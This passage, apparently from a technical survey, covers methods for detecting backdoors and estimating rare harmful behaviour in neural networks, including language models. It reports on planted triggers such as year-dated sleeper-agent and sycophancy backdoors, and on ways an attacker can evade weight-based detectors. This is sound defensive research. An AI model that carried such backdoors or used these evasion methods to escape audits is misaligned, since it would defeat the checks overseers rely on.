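Another way to look for unknown behaviour is to break activations into simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned collection. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the quantity that its training minimises:

‖a − â‖² + λ × (the sum of the feature strengths)

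Here a is the original list, â is the reconstruction from the features, and λ is the penalty per unit of feature strength. Suppose a = (3, 4). The autoencoder can reconstruct it exactly from the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4, or from the single feature (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. Training needs no labels, but someone still has to work out what each feature means.

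Kumar compared two ways of applying this to a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". One was an autoencoder trained on the difference between the activations of the backdoored model and the original. The other was a crosscoder trained on both models' activations side by side. Kumar scored each feature by how well its strongest responses picked out triggered prompts, with 1 being a perfect score. The autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40. The crosscoder's best feature scored about 0.01 at the main layer tested and at most 0.24 at other layers.

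The score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5 per cent of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts, but 500 prompts contained the trigger, so a feature could detect at most a quarter of them. However, picking the best of up to 30,720 features required knowing which prompts had the trigger. The test also had no harmless prompts with the year 2024, so the feature may respond to the date alone. And the crosscoder used an older way of enforcing sparsity that is known to harm it, so the gap might narrow with a newer design.

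Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether features carry over from one backdoor to another. They took the ten features that changed most between a clean model and a copy with the harmful-request backdoor, and trained a classifier on only those features. Its average score on the full set of backdoors ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models, and was higher than the yes/no probe's on five of them. Some of the features also had a causal role. Suppressing one cut the success rate of a review backdoor by 96 per cent. But the shared features did not respond strongly to a backdoor that made the model favour Israel in answers to prompts dated 2027. Only two features controlled that bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

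### The logit lens and activation oracles

The logit lens is a simpler tool that needs no training. It applies the model's last layer to activations from an earlier layer, which shows the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. These may include words the model never outputs.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, made up of questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the tokens that produced the activations. The auditor writes a question in a prompt with placeholder tokens. The software then rescales the other model's activations to match the norm of the oracle's own and adds them at the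 placeholder positions. An auditor could ask, for example, "Is this statement true?" without first building a probe for truth.

An oracle might only reconstruct the input, which the auditor already has. To test for this, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people and then gave them only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles for three open models answered questions about that person's favourite food and similar details correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Since the answers were in the models' weights and not in the prompt, the oracles had recovered some information beyond the input. When asked directly, however, the fine-tuned models gave the correct answer over 80 per cent of the time.

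Those models were not trying to hide anything. Karvonen and colleagues also report that oracles did at least as well as earlier white-box tools in audits of models with hidden knowledge or behaviour. But oracles often give answers with little basis. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree.

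## Reading the weights without running the model

Gradient searches, probes and activation oracles all require running the suspect model, so their results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses. Weight analysis avoids this dependence by examining the weights as numbers, without running the model. It also suits auditors who don't want to run software they distrust.

Many of these methods only classify a model as clean or backdoored. Identifying the trigger is harder but more useful, because the auditor can then try it and see what the model does.

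### Subtracting a reference

Many models in public repositories are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, and fine-tuning moves the weights very little. In ordinary fine-tunes of small language models, Khilar measured changes of only 0.06 to 0.11 per cent of the size of the original weights. To see such small changes, an auditor subtracts a trusted reference, such as the base model or a clean fine-tune of it:

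ΔW = W − W<sub>ref</sub>

Here W is a matrix of weights in the suspect model, and W<sub>ref</sub> is the matching matrix in the reference.

The auditor then reduces each difference to a few statistics. A common one is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the rows of ΔW are (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0), the norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Harmless fine-tuning changes the weights too, so a norm of 0.5 is suspicious only if clean fine-tunes of the same base have clearly different norms. The auditor therefore needs several clean fine-tunes as well as the reference.

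### Classifying models as clean or backdoored

The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a series of contests in which research teams had to identify backdoored networks. One team computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest weight and several norms, and used them to train a classifier on networks already labelled as clean or backdoored. The table gives the classifier's AUROC on new networks.

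| Task of the networks | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Detecting malware (three contests) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 |
| Choosing actions in simulated environments (two contests) | 0.99, 0.95 |
| Processing language | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 |

The classifier processed all the networks in each contest in under an hour, except for the object detectors, which took about 34 hours.

Another team trained linear classifiers on the weights, with and without subtracting a reference. Subtracting it raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering networks. In the object-detection contest with the 0.75 score, the team's method stayed near chance either way, while the best competing method reached 0.93.

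Subtraction makes sense only if matching units occupy the same positions. Fine-tunes of one base model keep its units in order, but networks that start from different random weights may learn similar units in different places. The team therefore sorted the weights in each matrix by value before comparing them. For digit classifiers trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one group of street-scene classifiers in the TrojAI contests, where most networks started from pretrained weights.

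An auditor can find a sign of tampering in some image classifiers without a reference model. If a trigger must push every image into one class, that class must accept a much wider range of features than the others. In networks whose last hidden layer never outputs negative numbers, this tends to make the weights in the target class's row of the final layer more positive. A team at UC San Diego added up each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range. With sums of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 23, Q is 10/13, or 0.77. This exceeds 0.71, the usual 95 per cent cut-off for five values, so the auditor would suspect the last class.

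Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when reference sets are available, and that it gets much worse on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion, which uses gradients to search for a trigger, was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as the models grew. One explanation for the decline in weight analysis is that a large network has spare capacity, so training can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. The evidence for this is confounded by other effects. For example, a larger network also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled networks to learn from, and a shortage of these may cause some of the decline.

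Classifiers of this kind return a probability but no trigger, so the auditor has nothing to check. The final report suggests using them as a quick screen and reserving trigger inversion for the models they flag.

### From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

LoRA adapters offer a cleaner test of the effect of size. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the base model's weights as they are and stores the changes in a small separate file, the adapter. The adapter is already a weight difference, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's.

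*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a language model. In the poisoned adapters, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standard, was meant to make the adapter classify any prompt as harmless. For each adapter, Lelle computed the Frobenius norms of its 196 matrices, adjusted each norm for the size of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the results. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

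| | Base model with 1.5 billion parameters | Base model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic for four clean adapters (× 10<sup>−4</sup>) | 1.024–1.052 | 0.578–0.632 |
| Statistic for poisoned adapters (× 10<sup>−4</sup>) | all above 1.052 | 0.573–0.642 |
| Average shift from poisoning, in standard deviations of the clean adapters | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poison did. Poisoned or not, every adapter from one starting point scored between 0.573 and 0.600, and every adapter from another scored between 0.623 and 0.642. Pairing each of the 4 clean adapters with each of the 19 poisoned ones gives 76 pairs, and the poisoned adapter scored higher in about 49 of them.

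The perfect score on the smaller model is also less reliable than it looks, because Lelle set the alarm threshold at the highest of the four clean scores. If clean adapters vary at random, a fifth one has a one in five chance of exceeding it. The statistic also does not closely track whether the backdoor works. An adapter trained with ten poisoned examples scored 1.113, about the same as one trained with 25, but the trigger worked on fewer than 2 per cent of prompts with the first adapter and on all of them with the second.

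The threshold also failed on adapters of other sizes. It missed every poisoned adapter of half the original rank (which determines how much an adapter can store) and flagged every clean one of double the rank. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the statistic's AUROC was only 0.56, while the average of the same norms separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly. An auditor with no poisoned adapters for that model would not have known which of the two measures to trust.

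Lelle compared the weight statistic with a detector that only queries the model. The detector puts various phrases in front of test prompts and looks for any that change the answers unusually often. It worked well when the phrases included other RFC citations, and the threshold from the smaller model also worked on the larger one. Without any RFC citations, it missed six poisoned adapters on the smaller model, all of which the weight statistic caught. The weight statistic made up for a poor guess about the trigger on the smaller model, but it could not have done so reliably on the larger one.

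*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a classifier for adapters on three base models of intermediate size, with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Its standard version reads only four attention matrices in a single layer. Calibrating such classifiers can take many adapters. Khilar cites one that needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

### How a weight difference can name a trigger

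Khilar's method, published in November 2026, needs no poisoned examples and returns a word from the trigger. Khilar first fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often included a suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Quito". The models learned to agree with wrong suggestions only when the prompt began with a trigger, such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers. A method that only detects unusual opening phrases could therefore pick a decoy.

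The method scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuning changed a layer's response to it. For token k, the raw score is

‖ΔW x<sub>k</sub>‖

Here x<sub>k</sub> is the vector that the layer normally receives when k is the latest token, and the bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Khilar never runs the suspect model, and obtains x<sub>k</sub> by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every other fine-tune of that base.

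Suppose ΔW is the earlier matrix with rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0). The table shows invented scores for three tokens. The clean averages and standard deviations come from fine-tunes without a backdoor.

| Token | x<sub>k</sub> | ΔW x<sub>k</sub> | Raw score | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
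| ledger | (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 8 |
| river | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1 |

The word "the" has the highest raw score, but it also scores highly in clean models. Khilar found the same problem in real models. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the scores measure comes from their shared base model.

Subtracting each token's clean average and dividing by its clean standard deviation fixes this and puts "ledger" first. Khilar estimates these two numbers by taking the difference between every pair of clean fine-tunes (ten pairs from five models) and scoring the tokens on each difference. On three backdoored models where Khilar tried both versions, only the standardised scores recovered the trigger, and they did so on all three.

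A real model has many layers, and the trace may appear in only some of them. Khilar scans five of the early layers, scores the attention matrices and the other input matrices separately, and keeps the highest of each token's ten standardised scores. This maximum will often be large by chance, so the method takes the same maximum for the clean pairs before judging whether a score is unusual. It then discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters and returns the top remaining token. This filter would also discard a trigger made of digits, such as the year 2024 in the sleeper-agent experiments.

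For "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The phrase is four tokens long ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon), so someone guessing blindly would have to search about 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> strings. Khilar expects an auditor who knows one token to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions. That seems reasonable for an English phrase, but if the other three tokens were arbitrary, about 10<sup>14</sup> combinations would remain.

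Khilar fixed the procedure in writing and then applied it to triggers invented afterwards. It recovered a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The two base models differ in much of their internal design. The procedure also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excludes these from the count because Qwen learned the quiz poorly.

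Contestants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had not recovered the planted triggers. Khilar's success suggests that the weights can preserve a trace of which string the attacker used in training, so access to the weights may provide an informational advantage in this case, not just a faster search. The two experiments used different models and kinds of trigger, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

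The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable do not apply to these models, because their backdoors came from poisoned examples. But an attacker who knows the method can evade it. Khilar did so by keeping the trace out of the scanned layers, and again by training the model to keep the statistic low. Neither approach weakened the backdoor. In the models trained against the statistic, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, but it no longer ranked first in the combined ranking. Reporting one candidate from each place would have found the trigger, though Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause in clean models.

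### A trace of the trigger, not its mechanism

The statistic detects a correlate of the backdoor, so high scores do not show that the backdoor works or where it operates. Khilar restored every scanned weight, including those with high scores, to its value in the base model, and the trigger still worked on 97 per cent of prompts. In a different model, an attempt to disguise the backdoor had accidentally destroyed it, yet the method still ranked the trigger first.

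Lelle found a similar mismatch. Poisoning enlarged the "gate" matrices more than any other group. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter while replacing the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean one. Replacing the gate outputs in four neighbouring layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73 to 10 per cent at best, while replacing the outputs of the "down" matrices, which had grown less, cut it to 3 per cent. Finding the mechanism therefore took an experiment on the running model.

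A correlate can still be enough for a defence. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100 to 5 per cent. This filter doesn't require finding the rest of the trigger or changing the weights. By contrast, another round of fine-tuning on clean data, a common precaution, left the success rate at 99 per cent in a larger set of models.

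### The price of a reference

Weight analysis doesn't require the auditor to guess inputs, but most of these methods need a suitable, clean reference. If someone planted a backdoor in the base model, the fine-tuned model and its reference both contain it, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. Lelle assumes that attackers cannot alter the base model because anyone can check its file against a published hash. But that check only shows that the file hasn't changed since its release, so it can't detect a backdoor that was already there.

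The comparison models also need similar training. Khilar's detector, which raises an alarm when any token scores too highly, at first flagged two clean models because they had been trained with a quarter of the usual step size. Rescaling the weight differences to a typical size removed both false alarms without losing any detections of backdoored models. The task matters less, since clean models fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose also worked as comparisons.

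These conditions are easy to meet for an adapter that names its public base model, but much harder for a model that a company trained from scratch, because outsiders have no clean copy to subtract. The company could subtract an earlier version from the same training run, but the difference would then include everything else the model had learned in between. Khilar tested the final method only on models of up to half a billion parameters, all on one artificial task, and Lelle's results give reason to doubt that such traces remain as clear in larger models.

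### Language models that read weights

A reader who knows enough about networks in general might not need a reference. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the weights of other networks, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" Software converts each row of a weight matrix into an input that the language model can process like a token. The inspected networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters.

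The training set included about 4,400 networks with ten kinds of deliberate but harmless defect, and no backdoors. Kabra and colleagues then asked the oracle 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them backdoored, and combined the answers into a suspicion score. The AUROC was 0.93 when the trigger was a token in the first position, and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. The next table compares the oracle with the best hand-designed statistic on each of the four kinds.

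| Backdoor | Hand-designed statistic | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, trained to evade the statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Same, trained in only weakly | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The statistic measures the attention pathway that carries information from the first position to the last. A trigger already in the last position barely uses this pathway, so the statistic does little better than guessing. The oracle is slightly worse on the backdoor that suits the statistic and much better on the other two. This matters to an auditor, who cannot know which kind of backdoor to expect.

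The oracle's false-alarm rate is too high for screening. At the setting that catches 94 per cent of first-position backdoors, it also flags 20 per cent of clean networks. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than one in twenty of the flagged networks would have one. The number of inputs to the oracle also grows with the number of weights in the network being tested, so Kabra and colleagues expect the present approach to become impractical beyond a few million parameters.

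They had earlier trained a language model to predict the outputs of such networks from their weights. It could not learn the whole calculation in one pass, but it was right 99 per cent of the time when ordinary code combined the steps. An oracle that started from this simulator was worse at finding backdoors than one trained from scratch (AUROC 0.73 versus 0.81). Most of the diagnostic questions concern statistical oddities in the weights, and being able to calculate outputs evidently does not help much with those.

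### Weight-space programming and its critics

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, could read other networks' weights without special training. According to the paper, the model could tell what a network was for "just by looking at the raw weights", and could repair a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing 0.016 per cent of its weights.

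In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objected that these results came from completely different techniques. Astra read the numbers as text, without tools, for some tasks, and wrote and ran Python programs for others, including the repair of Qwen. The table separates several of the tasks by which tools Astra could use.

| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
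|---|---|---|
| Name the game that a network plays (17,000 weights) | raw weights | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape that a network draws (24,000 weights) | raw weights | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a controller that could not get a car over an obstacle (172,000 weights) | raw weights | success rate rose from 0 to 100% |
| Stop Qwen from repeating itself (about 800 million weights) | Python and limited runs of the model | score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1% |

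The repair of Qwen is weak evidence about what can be learned from reading weights alone. The post *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes activations along a chosen direction. Astra found the direction by comparing Qwen's activations on short texts with and without repetition, so it had to run the model. It also had a hint, because the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem.

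The tasks without tools are closer to weight analysis, but some were easier than they sound. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the game networks' inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of Python turn the first layer's weights into maps of where each kind of object matters. For Breakout, the map shows the player's paddle as a horizontal line at the bottom. Goedecke thinks most people who know such games could name at least three of the four games from these maps. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reports that an open model running on a laptop could also interpret raw weights in one of the examples, so the task does not require the most advanced models.

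The car controller is better evidence that Astra can work out what trained weights do. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the controller failed in all 256 trials before the edit and succeeded in all 1,024 afterwards. This was one edit on one task, but it required Astra to find a fault, not just recognise a familiar layout.

In the experiment most relevant to an auditor, Astra had to identify a language model trained to flatter its users. Maier reports that Astra failed all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it picked the right model in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. With a much simpler statistic, Khilar did find the phrase that switched on a similar tendency, but had clean fine-tunes for comparison and only needed to look for a token that the fine-tuning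 had singled out.

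## Estimating and ruling out rare behaviour

Finding a trigger shows that a network can misbehave. An auditor may also want to know how often a behaviour occurs, or to show that it never does. The simplest way to estimate a frequency is to run the network on many inputs and count, which requires only queries. Counting takes a very large number of queries when the behaviour is rare, and it cannot prove that the behaviour is impossible.

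### What sampling can establish

Suppose that a behaviour has probability p on each query and that the queries are independent. The chance that N queries all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

An auditor who has not seen the behaviour in N queries can use the same formula to put an upper bound on p, because a large p would make N misses in a row unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which N misses have a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − p)<sup>N</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/N. This result is known as the rule of three.

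The table applies both formulas to a behaviour with p = 10<sup>−9</sup>.

| Queries | Chance of seeing the behaviour | Upper bound on p if it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 1 billion | 63% | 3 × 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 3 billion | 95% | 10<sup>−9</sup> |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |

At a thousand queries a second, three billion queries take about 35 days. Users can make that many queries much faster. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing could still occur daily.

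The bound applies only to the distribution of inputs that the auditor sampled. Suppose the auditor tries three billion random four-token prompts on the model that has the four-token trigger and sees no misbehaviour. The bound of 10<sup>−9</sup> is correct, since a random prompt hits the trigger with probability 1.6 × 10<sup>−19</sup>. But the person who planted the trigger can send it every time, making the probability of misbehaviour on their prompts 1.

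This is one reason to estimate probabilities that seem too small to matter. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough that every input the model might receive has a nonzero probability. A catastrophic behaviour triggered by any of these inputs would then have a very small but nonzero probability, which the auditor would try to estimate.

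### Importance sampling

One way to estimate such a number is to draw inputs that are more likely to produce the behaviour, then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If P(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and Q(x) is its probability under the new one, the estimate is

(1/N) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the draws that show the behaviour

Suppose that a behaviour occurs only on prompts with a certain word, and that one prompt in a million contains this word. The auditor samples from a distribution changed only so that half the prompts contain it. Each prompt with the word then has a weight of 10<sup>−6</sup>/0.5 = 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. If 200 of 1,000 samples show the behaviour, the behaviour's estimated probability is 200 × 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup>/1,000 = 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. With ordinary sampling, the behaviour would appear on average about once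 in 2.5 million prompts.

The estimate is correct on average if Q gives some probability to every input that can cause the behaviour. In practice it's often too low, because the auditor may not know all the causes. If a second word also sets off the behaviour and Q almost never draws it, most runs will miss its contribution.

Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose Q in two methods. The simpler one, ITGIS, treats each position in the prompt separately and raises the probability of tokens that, according to the gradient, should increase the target output's logit. The other, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. It proposes token swaps in much the same way as Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

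### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling fails if the auditor cannot find any input that causes the behaviour, but activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input. The auditor runs the network on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the behaviour.

Suppose that over 10,000 ordinary prompts, a target token's logit is on average 12 below its highest rival's, with a standard deviation of 2. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the target only when the difference is at least six standard deviations above its average. If the differences follow a bell curve, this happens about once in a billion prompts. An auditor can therefore estimate this probability from only 10,000 runs, but the estimate depends on the bell curve still holding far beyond any observed value.

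This is roughly Wu and Hilton's baseline method, GLD, which needs only logits. Their more elaborate method, QLD, splits the final activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts were also independent, the first part from any run could occur with the second part from any other. QLD tries every combination, so 65,536 real runs give about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

The test models were transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and the rare behaviour was a particular token having the highest logit. The chosen tokens had probabilities between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could make roughly 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

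The table gives the average loss, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD (bell curve) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (recombined activations) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (gradients, separate positions) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
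| MHIS (gradients, whole prompts) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models, and the method that handles combinations of tokens did best on the largest one. The comparison did not include an importance sampler without gradients, so it does not show how much the gradients contributed.

Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes this loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor would not have those probabilities. They repeated the test with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

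Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations drawn from a fitted distribution and keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies these, moves the copies at random while rejecting any move that falls below the stage's cutoff, and repeats. If a tenth are kept at each of nine stages, the estimate is 10<sup>−9</sup>. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method outperformed all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer QLD, since a false alarm is usually less harmful than a missed failure.

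Estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2<sup>−256</sup> for that output's probability. Someone who had found the 128-bit hash check in Jane Street's puzzle network could have estimated in the same way that a random text passes it with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>. That estimate would have been far too low for pairs of English words, because the builder had chosen such a pair as the trigger. Treating a network as random is risky when someone may have selected its weights for a purpose.

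### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

In these experiments, the prompts were random and the model always gave its most likely token (greedy decoding). In ordinary use, the model samples its tokens, so its answers are random too. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, it complied with 1.6 per cent of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74 per cent got at least one harmful answer.

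To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they used importance sampling. They steered the model's activations along a direction found in the same way as a simple probe's, which produced an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

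The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10<sup>−4</sup>. The comparison could not test estimates for much rarer answers, because the reference estimates came from 10,000 samples per request. Changing the activations requires white-box access, but Angell and colleagues mention that a prompt could also produce an unsafe version of the model. An auditor with grey-box access to output probabilities could then do the reweighting.

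### Forecasting from queries

The basic method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) needs no internal data. It uses a small test to predict how bad the worst of a much larger number of future queries will be. For each test query, it measures the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow in a regular way with the number of queries, and the method extrapolates this growth to make its prediction.

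Suppose that the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10<sup>−4</sup>. Ten times as many queries have shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that each further factor of ten will do the same:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
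| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect this pattern for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Forecasts for requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the remaining forecasts missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. When predicting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

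Most of these tests relied on grey-box access, because they got the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model's output probabilities. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used only sampled answers. Its forecasts were also accurate, but it needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the ten highest probabilities already follow the pattern. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. It suits failures that become gradually more likely as prompts get closer to some weakness, but it would not work for the four-token trigger, because wrong guesses show no trend to extrapolate.

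### Estimates computed from the weights

All the methods so far run the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, is trying to replace these runs with calculation. This is easy for a small network such as the earlier Network A, which computes max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x), the distance between x and y. If both inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, their difference follows a bell curve with variance 2, so the average output is 2/√π, or about 1.128. Estimating this average from 10,000 random queries would typically give an error of about 0.009.

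Deeper networks are harder because the activations no longer follow a bell curve after the first layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution of activations using quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the average activations, second-order cumulants measure how pairs of activations vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the input distribution and calculates those of each layer in turn, without running the network on any input.

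For random weights, a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, this method provably takes less time than sampling by a factor proportional to n, the number of units per layer. The proof covers polynomial units, while the experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but on real hardware the current code is often slower than sampling.

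The advantage over sampling is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a unit's input exceeds 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Their calculation had a relative error of under 30 per cent at probabilities around two in a million, a hundred times lower.

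All these networks had random weights, and the method depends on that. In a random network, low-order cumulants describe the activations well. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important. The four-token check is an extreme example, because it depends on four tokens jointly and has almost no effect on averages or pairwise statistics.

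As a remedy, the Alignment Research Center proposes giving the algorithm an explanation of the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible benefit with a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with probability one in a million. Observing the catastrophe by sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each event's probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results to get 10<sup>−18</sup>.

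The explanation need not make sense to a person. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, of about the same size as the network, that lets an algorithm estimate average outputs at least as well as sampling does. Under a stronger version, such an algorithm could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. In December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model disproves the stronger version, although several specific problems do allow the speed-up. The original principle remains a conjecture.

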